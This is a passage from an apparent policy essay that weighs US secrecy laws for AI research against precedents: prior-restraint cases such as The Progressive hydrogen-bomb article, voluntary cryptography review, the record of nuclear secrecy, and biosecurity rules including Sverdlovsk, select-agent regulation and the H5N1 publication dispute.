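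Congress would have to pass a new statute to stop the team with private money. Mark and Scher found in September 2025 that no agency had standing authority to classify AI research. An agency that relied on a broad reading of an older law would probably lose in court, because since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court has required clear authorization from Congress for rules of great economic or political importance. Executive Order 14409, issued nine months after their study, did not supply the missing authority, because a president cannot create such a power over private research by order.

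A statute modelled on the Atomic Energy Act would name an agency, set penalties, allow injunctions and provide for declassification. Most of these provisions could closely follow the nuclear act, but the definition of secret information could not. If it included all data on the design or training of frontier models, it would cover university textbooks and thousands of published papers. Congress faced a similar problem in 1945, when the first draft of the Atomic Energy Act was meant to leave basic science free and restrict only related technical information. Quist reports that the drafters found the line too difficult to draw, and the final act restricted nearly everything.

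A narrower definition might cover only methods that reduce training costs by a large factor. But nobody can be sure that a method does this until someone has tried it at scale, and by then the team may have discussed it with dozens of colleagues. If the information were born secret, those conversations would already have been unlawful disclosures. Requiring the team to report a promising result and wait a fixed time for a decision would be fairer, although the agency would then have many papers to review.

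The usual procedure for making rules includes public comment and up to 90 days of White House review at each of two stages, and AI methods could change while officials were still defining them. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from much of this procedure, but the exemption would also remove the main opportunity for outside researchers to point out that a definition was too broad.

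### Prior restraint

The statute would then face the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, government orders that stop speech before publication, because the public never gets to judge what the government has suppressed. But courts do not rule them out. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court suggested that a government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

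Forty years later the Nixon administration tried to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The Court ruled for the newspapers six to three, because the government had not overcome the heavy presumption against prior restraints. The six justices did not agree on a test, and lawyers usually take one from Justice Potter Stewart's separate opinion, which would allow a restraint only where disclosure is sure to do direct, immediate and irreparable harm to the country or its people.

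The government met that standard in one court in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He wanted to show that official secrecy kept the public out of the debate about nuclear weapons. He had no clearance and had worked from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. After the magazine sent a draft to the Energy Department to check its accuracy, the government asked a federal court to forbid publication.

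The magazine argued that Morland had only compiled public information, and that the Atomic Energy Act was too vague and broad to apply to the press. The government replied that the article contained ideas that were not public in that form, and that a combination of harmless facts could itself be a secret. It also relied on the born-secret doctrine, under which Morland's lack of access to classified documents made no difference.

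Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide to building a hydrogen bomb, but thought it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would limit the magazine's freedom to publish, but wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war. He distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers, which were historical documents whose release mainly risked embarrassment. He also gave great weight to the specific statute Congress had passed on nuclear information, whereas no statute had authorized an injunction against the newspapers in 1971.

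The magazine appealed, but the appeals court never ruled. In September a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that autumn. The Supreme Court has never decided whether born secrecy is constitutional. Warren's decision does not bind other courts, so it shows only that one judge accepted a prior restraint on technical information about the most destructive weapon in existence.

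### Whether a court would accept secrecy for AI research

Mark and Scher conclude that a scheme to classify AI research would be a classic prior restraint and therefore presumptively unconstitutional. They think the government could defend the scheme only with hard evidence of destructive power, which it had for nuclear weapons but, as of September 2025, lacked for AI. Their conclusion deserves some weight because it goes against their own preferences. They consider classifying AI research a sound policy, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt dangerous AI development.

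A government lawyer could still make a serious case. Judge Warren compared the harm from two possible mistakes without waiting for proof that Morland's article would cause an explosion, and a judge who believed that an AI paper could help someone kill millions might reason the same way. Congress could strengthen the case by writing specific findings into the statute. The government could also show the judge classified test results in private, and since the order of June 2026 it has had an official process for producing them, at least on cyberattacks. Finally, the public can debate AI policy without every detail of a training method, much as Warren thought it could debate nuclear policy without the technical details of the bomb.

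The Supreme Court has also accepted predictions of harm in a national security case. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving conflicts, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. Mark and Scher use the case to defend licensing the release of models, which they think would face a lower legal burden than making research secret. The precedent is much weaker for research papers, because the ban applied to people who worked directly with terrorist groups and did not restrict independent advocacy. A team that posts a paper publicly is closer to an independent advocate. It is also disputed whether model weights count as speech.

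A court would probably not let the government suppress the imagined training paper. The harm would be irreparable, because nobody can recall a published method, but it would be neither direct nor immediate. Someone would still have to raise 100 million dollars, obtain the chips, train a model and then misuse it, and the government could intervene at each step. The result could be different for a paper that explained how to make a widely available model give reliable help with a particular pathogen, because a reader could use it the same day. A secrecy statute thus has a better chance in court if it covers specific instructions for causing harm rather than progress in AI generally.

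Congress could also punish researchers and publishers after publication instead of relying on injunctions. Such a law would avoid the presumption against prior restraints, though courts would still review it under the First Amendment. This would make little difference to most researchers, since few would publish a paper that might send them to prison for ten years. It would matter more to a determined publisher like *The Progressive*, which could accept the risk and publish anyway.

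Chinese law gives researchers much less protection. China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, counts some scientific and technological matters as state secrets and requires companies and citizens, as well as officials, to keep them. The secrecy authorities settle disputes over what counts as a state secret. A Chinese team with the same training method would have no realistic chance of defending publication in court. The government has nevertheless let Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models along with detailed technical reports, so a state with broad legal powers does not necessarily keep its AI research secret.

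### Voluntary review in cryptography

The US government faced a similar choice over cryptography in the late 1970s. Until then the National Security Agency (NSA) had dominated research on codes, but academics had begun to publish strong ciphers. In 1977 an NSA employee warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that its members might break export law by presenting such work at an international conference. The agency said he had written on his own initiative. The next year the Patent Office put a secrecy order on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, but withdrew it within months, after he and his university protested.

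Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, then argued publicly that unrestricted publication could harm national security, and the agency sought legal authority to review papers in advance. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group in which the NSA took part. In 1981 the group recommended voluntary review instead. Authors could send manuscripts to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask for changes or a delay, but the authors would make the final decision. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he considered even voluntary review an unnecessary restriction.

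This kind of arrangement raises hardly any constitutional problem as long as it remains voluntary. Physicists did something similar in 1940, before the United States entered the war. According to Quist, a committee of scientists reviewed papers on nuclear fission and held back sensitive ones, promising to publish them later with their original dates so the authors would keep credit. The same promise might persuade AI researchers to accept a delay.

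But voluntary review can't stop an author who disagrees from publishing, and academic cryptography kept growing after 1981. Such review also depends on a manageable number of papers and on reviewers whose judgement the authors respect. Cryptographers in 1981 were a small community, and the NSA knew the subject. AI researchers publish tens of thousands of papers a year, and the people best able to recognise a dangerous advance often work for the authors' competitors. A workable scheme would have to focus on a few subjects and use reviewers with no commercial interest in the result.

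President Reagan set the general policy for universities in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. Under the directive, these results should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the government should classify it, preferably deciding before the work begins whether classification is likely to be necessary. Agencies should not impose vaguer restrictions on work they have left unclassified.

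The university team's training method would fit this definition well if a federal grant had paid for it. A company's secret method would not fit it, because the directive distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research, whose results companies ordinarily keep to themselves. The directive also would not stop Congress from passing a secrecy law for AI, since it makes an exception for statutory restrictions.

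## What nuclear secrecy achieved and what it cost

The case for a secrecy law on AI depends on whether secrecy slows rivals and how it affects the people who work under it. The history of nuclear weapons provides more than eighty years of evidence on both questions. That evidence is limited because nobody can observe how the Cold War would have gone without secrecy, but it is good enough to correct some popular accounts.

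### The withheld graphite paper

Physicists achieved the most famous success of nuclear secrecy before the government took part. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist at Columbia University, began asking colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to hold back papers on uranium fission because he feared that German scientists would use them to build a bomb. Quist reports that most American and British physicists were receptive, but that the plan failed that year, partly because of poor communication with Frédéric Joliot's group in France. The physicists tried again in 1940 and withheld several important papers from publication.

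Quist thinks the most important of the withheld papers was an American one reporting how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and the American result indicated that graphite, a form of carbon, would work well. German physicists concluded from their own measurements that it would not, so they turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. On this account, the German programme might have gone very differently if its scientists had read the American paper.

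Newer research gives secrecy much less credit. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) re-examines the main German experiment, which Walther Bothe carried out in January 1941. Bothe's graphite was unsuitable because it contained too much boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Werner Heisenberg, the programme's best-known physicist, later blamed Bothe for leaving air between the graphite blocks. But in the paper's simulations, even 1 per cent of air more than doubled the absorption, and Bothe's readings showed no such effect.

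Impurities added about five times as much neutron absorption to Bothe's graphite as to the best American graphite of the time. Pure carbon measures 3.2 millibarns, a unit for how readily an atom captures neutrons, while the American graphite measured 4.1 and Bothe's 7.7. Most of the American advantage came from a petroleum coke from Pennsylvania that happened to contain little boron. German manufacturers had used imported American coke until January 1940 and then increasingly had to rely on coal. Enrico Fermi's tests in New York in January 1941 were as discouraging as Bothe's, according to EPJ H's *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program* (2025), and the Americans found the better coke only later that year.

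Publishing the withheld paper might still have helped the Germans a little. Bothe wrongly believed that carbon itself absorbed most of the neutrons, and the American figure could have sent him looking for purer graphite. But his colleague Wilhelm Hanle found the boron within months anyway, and Germany lacked the raw material to do much about it. Another withheld paper, by Louis Turner at Princeton, suggested making plutonium in a reactor. Withholding it probably gained even less time, since Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed a similar route to a bomb in a report to the German army that same summer.

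Historians now mostly think Germany did not build a bomb because Nazi officials and German scientists did not expect nuclear weapons to be ready in time for the war. *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, in Physics Today, traces this view to a 1989 book by Mark Walker. Szilard's campaign was a sensible precaution given what he knew, but it probably changed little.

Secrecy also helped reveal the American bomb project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Rivals could draw a similar conclusion if several AI laboratories suddenly stopped publishing on one subject.

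### Spies and official disclosures

General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, the army programme that built the bomb, allowed people only the information they needed for their own jobs. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, needed to know about the plutonium bomb for his job, so this rule did not stop him from giving the Soviet Union a detailed description of it. Groves later admitted to Congress that his censors had been better at stopping leaks to the press, allies and legislators than at catching spies. Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues (2023) recount this in *Roundtable Review 15-11*, a set of reviews of *Restricted Data*, the historian Alex Wellerstein's 2021 book on American nuclear secrecy.

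Estimates of how much time the spies saved Soviet scientists vary. The Federation of American Scientists has cited estimates of about two years, while Wellerstein thinks they saved little time, if any. The stolen designs still left Soviet scientists with a great deal to do. Soviet solder, washers and epoxies differed from American ones, so engineers had to measure their properties even when they had the full American details. The programme was also short of uranium. Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the first Soviet bomb, recalled that about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide seized in Germany in 1945 had saved roughly a year. If so, that uranium may have saved as much time as the spies inside Los Alamos did.

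The US government itself revealed some of the most useful information. Quist, in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, counts the bombing of Hiroshima as the first declassification, because it proved that a uranium bomb worked. Nagasaki then showed that a plutonium bomb did too. On 11 August 1945, two days after Nagasaki, the government released the Smyth Report, a general account of the bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The scientists involved wanted citizens to understand the new weapon, and the army wanted to mark the limit of what its staff could discuss.

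Smyth and Richard Tolman, an adviser to Groves, wrote rules for what the report could contain. Each item had to help readers understand the project or be useful to American scientists, and it had to be something competent scientists already knew or could guess. It also had to have no real bearing on bomb production or be something that about 15 scientists in a well-equipped college laboratory could rediscover within a year. A similar test would suit AI research because it takes into account how much time secrecy would gain as well as how important a result is.

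The report left out how the bomb was built but described which ways of producing the explosive material had worked, so foreign scientists could avoid some dead ends. The Americans cut a sentence about an unexpected reactor problem from their second edition, but the careful translation that the Soviet Union soon published included it. The translators had evidently compared the two editions, and they may have learned from the cut that the sentence was important.

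### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began testing how much protection secrecy still gave. It asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from public sources alone. Robert Selden joined them in 1965. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, the physicists could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that facial expressions would not reveal whether they were on the right track. They also needed security clearances, because any design they produced would be classified from the moment they created it.

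They finished in about three years. A veteran designer told them afterwards that their weapon would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's. The laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could produce a credible design without stolen secrets.

The result is less general than it sounds. The participants ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and the laboratory's James Frank doubted that any three physicists could have done the same. Unlike the wartime scientists, they knew that a bomb was possible, and they could use two decades of open literature. They also never built anything. Frank stressed that stolen blueprints convey some facts but not the understanding people gain from practice, which scholars call tacit knowledge.

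### Secret information and scarce material

Making the plutonium would have been much harder than designing the weapon. Three people designed it, but the laboratory estimated that the plants to make the plutonium would cost about 60 million dollars, roughly 600 million today, and employ several hundred people.

Writers on opposite sides of the secrecy debate have reached similar conclusions about this difference. A law review article in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) argues that the obstacles to building a bomb are a lack of skilled scientists, expensive plants and fissile material, and are "not informational". The article opposed the court order against *The Progressive*, so its author had a reason to play down the value of information. The Energy Department had the opposite incentive, but Quist reports that a review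 group it appointed concluded in 1997 that classification "may delay, but cannot prevent" a first-generation nuclear weapon. The group thought secrecy could do more against advanced weapons, by making them much slower and more expensive to develop.

Information matters most when it helps a state make fissile material, which is scarce. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took designs for enrichment centrifuges from a Dutch contractor to URENCO, a European enrichment company. Pakistan built its bomb programme around them, and Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Better secrecy at the contractor might have delayed several weapons programmes.

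Openness helped Iraq less. In the 1980s Iraq tried to enrich uranium with electromagnetic separators, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and later declassified, but by the 1991 Gulf War it had made only small amounts of low-enriched uranium. Using the declassified method still required magnets, power and engineers who could make it work.

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today. Secrecy and control of fissile material are not the only reasons the number stayed low, since many states that could have built a bomb chose not to, often because they had an ally's protection or had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Wellerstein thinks the value of nuclear secrets is overblown, but says that after years of study he still does not know whether secrecy worked. It is clearer that the scarcity of fissile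 material did more than secrecy to slow the spread of the bomb, and that secrecy helped most where it protected the means of producing that material.

### What secrecy did to safety

Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, later described how compartmentalization had created a danger at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium. Most of the staff did not know what the uranium was for. Feynman's colleague Emilio Segrè visited the plant and saw workers moving a uranium solution in large containers. They told him they planned to handle enriched uranium the same way.

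The army knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed and assumed that smaller amounts were safe. But water slows neutrons, so a much smaller amount in solution can start a chain reaction. The radiation could kill people nearby, even though there would be no nuclear explosion. Feynman found dangerous arrangements in the storerooms at Oak Ridge. He insisted on telling the staff the reason for the safety rules, because he thought they could not follow rules they did not understand. The officers agreed, and the engineers changed their designs.

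Feynman was a gifted storyteller recalling events from decades earlier, so he may have embellished the story. Quist is more cautious, writing only that compartmentalisation allegedly almost led to such an accident at one of the Oak Ridge plants. Feynman's explanation is still convincing, because the army had withheld the information its staff needed to recognise the danger.

Secrecy also protected officials from the people they had harmed. Between 1945 and 1947, government-funded doctors injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients, nearly all without their informed consent, to learn how the body retains it. In 1995 a presidential advisory committee on these and many other radiation experiments reported that officials of the Atomic Energy Commission had told their classification staff not to release documents about experiments on people. The reasons, which Quist quotes from the committee,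 included public relations, "legal suits" and "administrative embarrassment", none of which concerned national security. Current rules forbid officials to classify information for such reasons, but outsiders who cannot read the documents can rarely catch a violation.

Ordinary caution produced far more unnecessary secrecy than bad faith did, because officials can lose their careers for releasing a real secret but seldom suffer for classifying too much. A commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan reported in 1997 that the government classified too much and kept it secret for too long. Officials marked information Top Secret about 400,000 times in 1995, a label for information whose release would cause exceptionally grave damage. The commission described secrecy as a form of regulation whose burdens the public cannot see. It also argued that officials protect real secrets less carefully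 when so much trivial material has the same label.

Too much secrecy can even cause leaks, because somebody eventually has to sort through the backlog of classified documents. In 1973 about 25 reviewers at Los Alamos went through 388,092 documents in 33 days, or roughly 470 each per day, and declassified most of them. Five years later a visitor to the laboratory's library found one of the documents on the open shelves, and it contained important secrets of weapon design. Government auditors reported that the laboratory had wrongly declassified 6 per cent of the documents it released in 1973. In 1995 a National Academy of Sciences committee recommended strict security around a few narrow subjects and less secrecy elsewhere. It also wanted to put the burden of proof on anyone arguing for secrecy.

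### Why officials opened reactor science

Some of the people who knew the secrets best doubted from the start that secrecy would help science or security for long. In November 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists, chaired by Tolman and including J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised Groves on what to release. It saw good reasons for tight control if war was likely within five or ten years, but warned that such control would weaken the country "disastrously" over perhaps twenty. The following year, senior project reviewers wrote that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information", and that trying to hide them for even a year or two was bad for the country.

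Their advice had its largest effect a decade later. By then the Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs, so secrecy protected much less of an American lead. President Eisenhower wanted to offer the world peaceful nuclear technology, and American companies wanted to build power stations. In borderline cases, the Atomic Energy Commission asked whether releasing information would help the American programme more than an enemy's. For civilian reactors the answer was increasingly yes, partly because foreign governments were unlikely to buy American technology they could not examine.

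Between April 1955 and February 1956, 35 scientists and engineers reviewed 30,773 secret reports, declassified 10,916 of them and moved another 8,574 to a lower level of secrecy. The commission also reviewed about 11,000 documents for a United Nations conference on peaceful nuclear energy in Geneva in August 1955. The conference papers filled 16 volumes, according to Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, and a second conference three years later produced 33 more. By 1959 the United States had declassified all its information on civilian nuclear power, while most of what it knew about weapons and uranium enrichment remained secret.

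This openness also helped weapons programs, because some civilian technology had military uses. In 1960 the commission released nearly everything about isolating and handling plutonium, which Quist notes was useful for weapons as well as power stations. India relied partly on foreign training and published American methods when it built the plant that separated the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. But it also needed a reactor from Canada and heavy water from the United States, so both countries could have set stricter conditions on what they supplied without keeping the science secret. Openness was still the better policy for most reactor research, provided that governments kept control of the fuel and the plants that made it.

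### Whether AI has the features that made control possible

Nuclear control worked as well as it did because the essential material was scarce, the work took place at a few large sites, and only each country's government could legally buy the finished weapon.

AI depends on a scarce input, advanced chips, mainly during training. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, and its weights are easy to copy. Someone who steals the weights also avoids the problem of tacit knowledge that Frank described. A spy who stole a bomb design still had to find plutonium and skilled engineers, but a thief with a model's weights has the working product and needs only the chips to run it. Secrecy about weights could therefore be worth more than secrecy about a bomb design ever was, as long as nobody has published a similar model.

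The largest training runs take place at relatively few sites, and guards can protect a data centre much as they protected Oak Ridge, but the knowledge is harder to contain. Wartime physicists lived behind fences and could not leave for a competitor, while AI researchers change employers, start companies and work in several countries. A government that classified today's basic methods would have trouble working out how much was already public, as the Energy Department did in the *Progressive* case.

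AI differs most from the bomb in who uses it. No business needed a warhead, so keeping warhead designs secret did little harm to the civilian economy. Millions of people and companies use AI, and many of them need to know how a model behaves before they can rely on it. The civilian reactor is a closer precedent in this respect, because the government opened up reactor science once it wanted an industry to grow. Secrecy would also be hard to reverse if it did too much harm. In his reply to the reviewers of his book, Wellerstein lists AI among the fields where people now debate secrecy, and warns that systems of secrecy are easier to create than to undo.

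## What secrecy and security rules did to biology

Biology is a closer parallel to AI than nuclear physics is. Most biological knowledge has civilian uses, and hospitals, universities and drug companies in nearly every country rely on it. Dangerous biological material also copies itself, so a thief needs only a few cells, and the laboratory may never notice the loss, as with stolen model weights. The United States and the Soviet Union ran secret biological weapons programmes. When the United States later regulated civilian laboratories that held dangerous pathogens, it left them free to publish.

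The comparison has limits. Frontier model weights are easier to control in one respect, because they exist only where someone has trained or copied them, whereas many dangerous pathogens occur in nature and a thief who cannot steal one may find it in a sick animal. But weights are harder to control once they leak, because a stolen pathogen, unlike a stolen model, is of little use without practical skill. Frontier models also have millions of users, while only a few hundred American organisations hold the most tightly regulated pathogens.

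### The American and Soviet weapons programmes

The United States began developing biological weapons during the Second World War. The Army had a research laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, an open-air test site in Utah and a production plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas (Tucker and Mahan, 2009, *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*). Secrecy hid both the weapons and experiments on the public. In 1950 a Navy ship sprayed bacteria that researchers considered harmless over San Francisco to see how far they would drift, and residents did not find out until 1976. In 1977 the Army told the Senate that it had carried out 239 open-air tests between 1949 and 1969.

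President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and toxins three months later. The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next three years but kept its research on defences, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. Civilian scientists took over much of the weapons complex. In January 1971 Nixon turned the Pine Bluff plant into a toxicology centre, and in October he assigned 68 acres and 67 buildings at Fort Detrick to cancer research, according to the National Cancer Institute's *About NCI Frederick*.

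Converting the buildings was easier than creating a leading research centre in them. A contractor ran the cancer centre for 10 million dollars. A review committee found that the centre did its assigned work reasonably well but had become mainly a supplier of products and services to other scientists. The Cancer Letter's *Frederick Center Should Have Top Scientist As Director* reports that Nixon had intended something much more ambitious.

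The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to do civilian research. Western governments had little idea of the programme's size until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one institute, defected to Britain in 1989. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* notes that President Boris Yeltsin later admitted the programme had continued throughout the Cold War.

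Many Soviet scientists thought the United States was cheating too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy chief, who emigrated to the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's announcement was a trick. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued that US counterintelligence had encouraged this belief by using double agents to pass false reports to Moscow. The cancer laboratories at Fort Detrick did not change Soviet minds, perhaps because the Army still did defensive research at the same base. The convention provided no inspectors to check. Alibek changed his mind only after touring Fort Detrick, Pine Bluff and other American sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991, nearly twenty years after the convention opened for signature.

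### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began to die of anthrax, a bacterial disease that mainly affects livestock. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while US agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city. In 1988 Soviet doctors came to the United States and reported 96 cases and 64 deaths. They attributed all the deaths to intestinal anthrax, which people catch by eating infected meat.

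Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged the Nixon administration to give up biological weapons, was among the Americans who found this account plausible, though he wanted more evidence. Records published by the National Security Archive show that he had earlier doubted the intelligence reports of an accident. Even a leading expert with access to those reports could not work out what had happened while the Soviet government controlled the evidence.

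Meselson finally took a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) explains that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so the team had to reconstruct the outbreak from other sources. They compared a list of 68 dead, which the Russian government had compiled to compensate families, with gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They also asked relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and nine survivors or their families, where the victims had been before they fell ill.

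The researchers identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. The official death count was therefore nearly right, but the official cause was false. The team mapped the 66 patients whose homes and workplaces it knew, and 60 of them fell within a narrow strip about four kilometres long that ran south from the military laboratory. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Five victims who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes inside the strip, starting on Monday 2 April. Weather records showed that the wind had blown along the strip for most of that day and rarely did so during the rest of the month. The team concluded that anthrax had escaped from the laboratory on 2 April.

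They could not establish why. Alibek, who was not there at the time, told PBS Frontline, an American documentary series, that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system and that someone noticed soon afterwards. If so, the military could have warned the city's doctors almost at once. Instead, the doctors had to identify anthrax themselves, and they confirmed it on 11 April. By the end of that day at least 21 people had died, according to the dates in the study's case table. Most victims fell ill more than a week after the leak, so an immediate warning would have given doctors time to hand out antibiotics.

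The false explanation also diverted part of the response. Doctors gave antibiotics to patients' households and vaccinated tens of thousands of people, but officials also burned meat at road checkpoints and put up posters warning about sick animals. Secrecy had made an accident more likely at Oak Ridge, and in Sverdlovsk it made an accident deadlier after it had happened.

### Rules for civilian laboratories

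The United States relied on registration and inspection for civilian laboratories. In 1996, Congress ordered the health department to list dangerous pathogens and toxins, called select agents, and to regulate their transfer between laboratories. Letters containing anthrax spores killed five Americans in autumn 2001, and Congress responded with two much stricter laws, as the article *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* describes. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 restricted access to select agents, and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 required laboratories that possessed them to register, even if they never transferred them.

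A laboratory registers with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or with the Department of Agriculture if the agent threatens animals or plants. The FBI checks everyone who will have access. The law excludes people with serious criminal records and most citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, among others. Government inspectors visit the laboratory, and its staff must keep inventories and report any theft, loss or release. Since 2012 the strictest requirements have applied only to a shorter list of the most dangerous agents. AI rules could be graded by danger in the same way.

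Under these rules, a registered scientist may still publish findings about anthrax, discuss them with foreign colleagues and criticise the regulator. A similar system for AI would let a company keep its model if it registered, screened the staff with access to the weights and admitted inspectors. Its researchers could continue to publish.

Screening has a weakness, because the person who misuses a pathogen may already have permission to handle it. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines at Fort Detrick, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

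### What the rules cost

Many scientists expected the new laws to drive researchers out of the field. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) tested this by analysing papers published before and after 2002 on two select agents, the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. It compared them with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the rules do not cover.

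After 2002 more researchers published on the restricted pathogens each year, more newcomers entered the field, and more organisations worked together. The feared exodus of researchers did not happen, and research did not become concentrated in a few powerful institutions. But authors came and went faster than in the comparison field, and the number of papers per million dollars of US funding fell steeply. The table uses the figures in CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010), from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre.

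| Organism | Papers per million dollars before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium (restricted) | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus (restricted) | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (unrestricted) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on the unrestricted bacterium also became more expensive, so the new laws cannot explain the whole change. Relative to that bacterium, the cost of a paper rose about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. Even these figures may overstate the rules' effect, because the government spent heavily on defence against bioterrorism after 2001, and some of that money paid for buildings and drug development, which produce few papers. The researchers also could not match individual grants to papers.

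Scientists' accounts suggest the rules caused a good part of the increase. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Army virologist Lisa Hensley told Grant that she had waited about a month for access to a high-security laboratory in 1998, while new staff in 2010 waited six to nine months. She had also spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from Germany, taken from an American soldier who had died of the infection. Martin Hugh-Jones, who had helped Meselson investigate Sverdlovsk, said it was becoming "grossly impossible to do meaningful research". In *Today's World*, Wilkie describes a scientist with $3 million from the Defense Department who waited nearly three years for the anthrax strain she needed.

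The rules affected public health research too. According to The Scientist, John Galgiani, who studied an outbreak of valley fever, a lung disease, in Arizona, found that hospital laboratories were destroying patients' samples instead of sending them to him because shipping them had become so burdensome. A hospital gains nothing from research on its leftover samples, so even modest paperwork can lead it to throw them away. AI companies might react the same way if the law made it burdensome to give outside safety researchers access to a model.

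Despite these costs, outsiders could at least see what the rules were doing. Dias and colleagues could estimate the loss of efficiency because scientists still published their work, which nobody can do for a secret programme. Accidents also became public sooner. In June 2014 the CDC announced that about 75 of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax. Nobody fell ill, the agency published an account of its mistakes the next month, and Congress questioned its director in public. The system still missed serious errors. In 2015 a private company discovered live anthrax in a sample from the Defense Department's Utah test site. The department then found that the site had been sending out live anthrax for about a decade, in samples that staff believed they had sterilised.

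### The H5N1 papers

The select agent rules did not cover research that was dangerous to publish. Reppy's *Regulating Biotechnology in the Age of Homeland Security* describes how leading biology journals agreed to censor themselves after the 2001 letters. They did not have a hard case until 2011, when two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Ferret airways are similar to human ones, so the viruses might have been able to cause a pandemic.

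The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals leave out the most sensitive details. In March 2012 the board reversed its advice after reviewing revised manuscripts, as Health Meaning's *Flu researcher Ron Fouchier loses legal fight Over H5N1* (2017) recounts. The original recommendation was difficult to carry out, partly because nobody had a workable way to give the full papers only to scientists who needed them. It also came late, since Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May.

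The Dutch government had more power over Fouchier's paper. It told him that sending the manuscript to the journal *Science* in the United States would be an export of controlled technology, which required a licence. Officials saw no other legal instrument available, according to slides from the United Nations disarmament office, UNODA (2021). Fouchier at first refused to apply for the licence, but later applied under protest. He could otherwise have faced up to six years in prison, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The government granted the licence on 27 April 2012, and *Science* published the paper in June.

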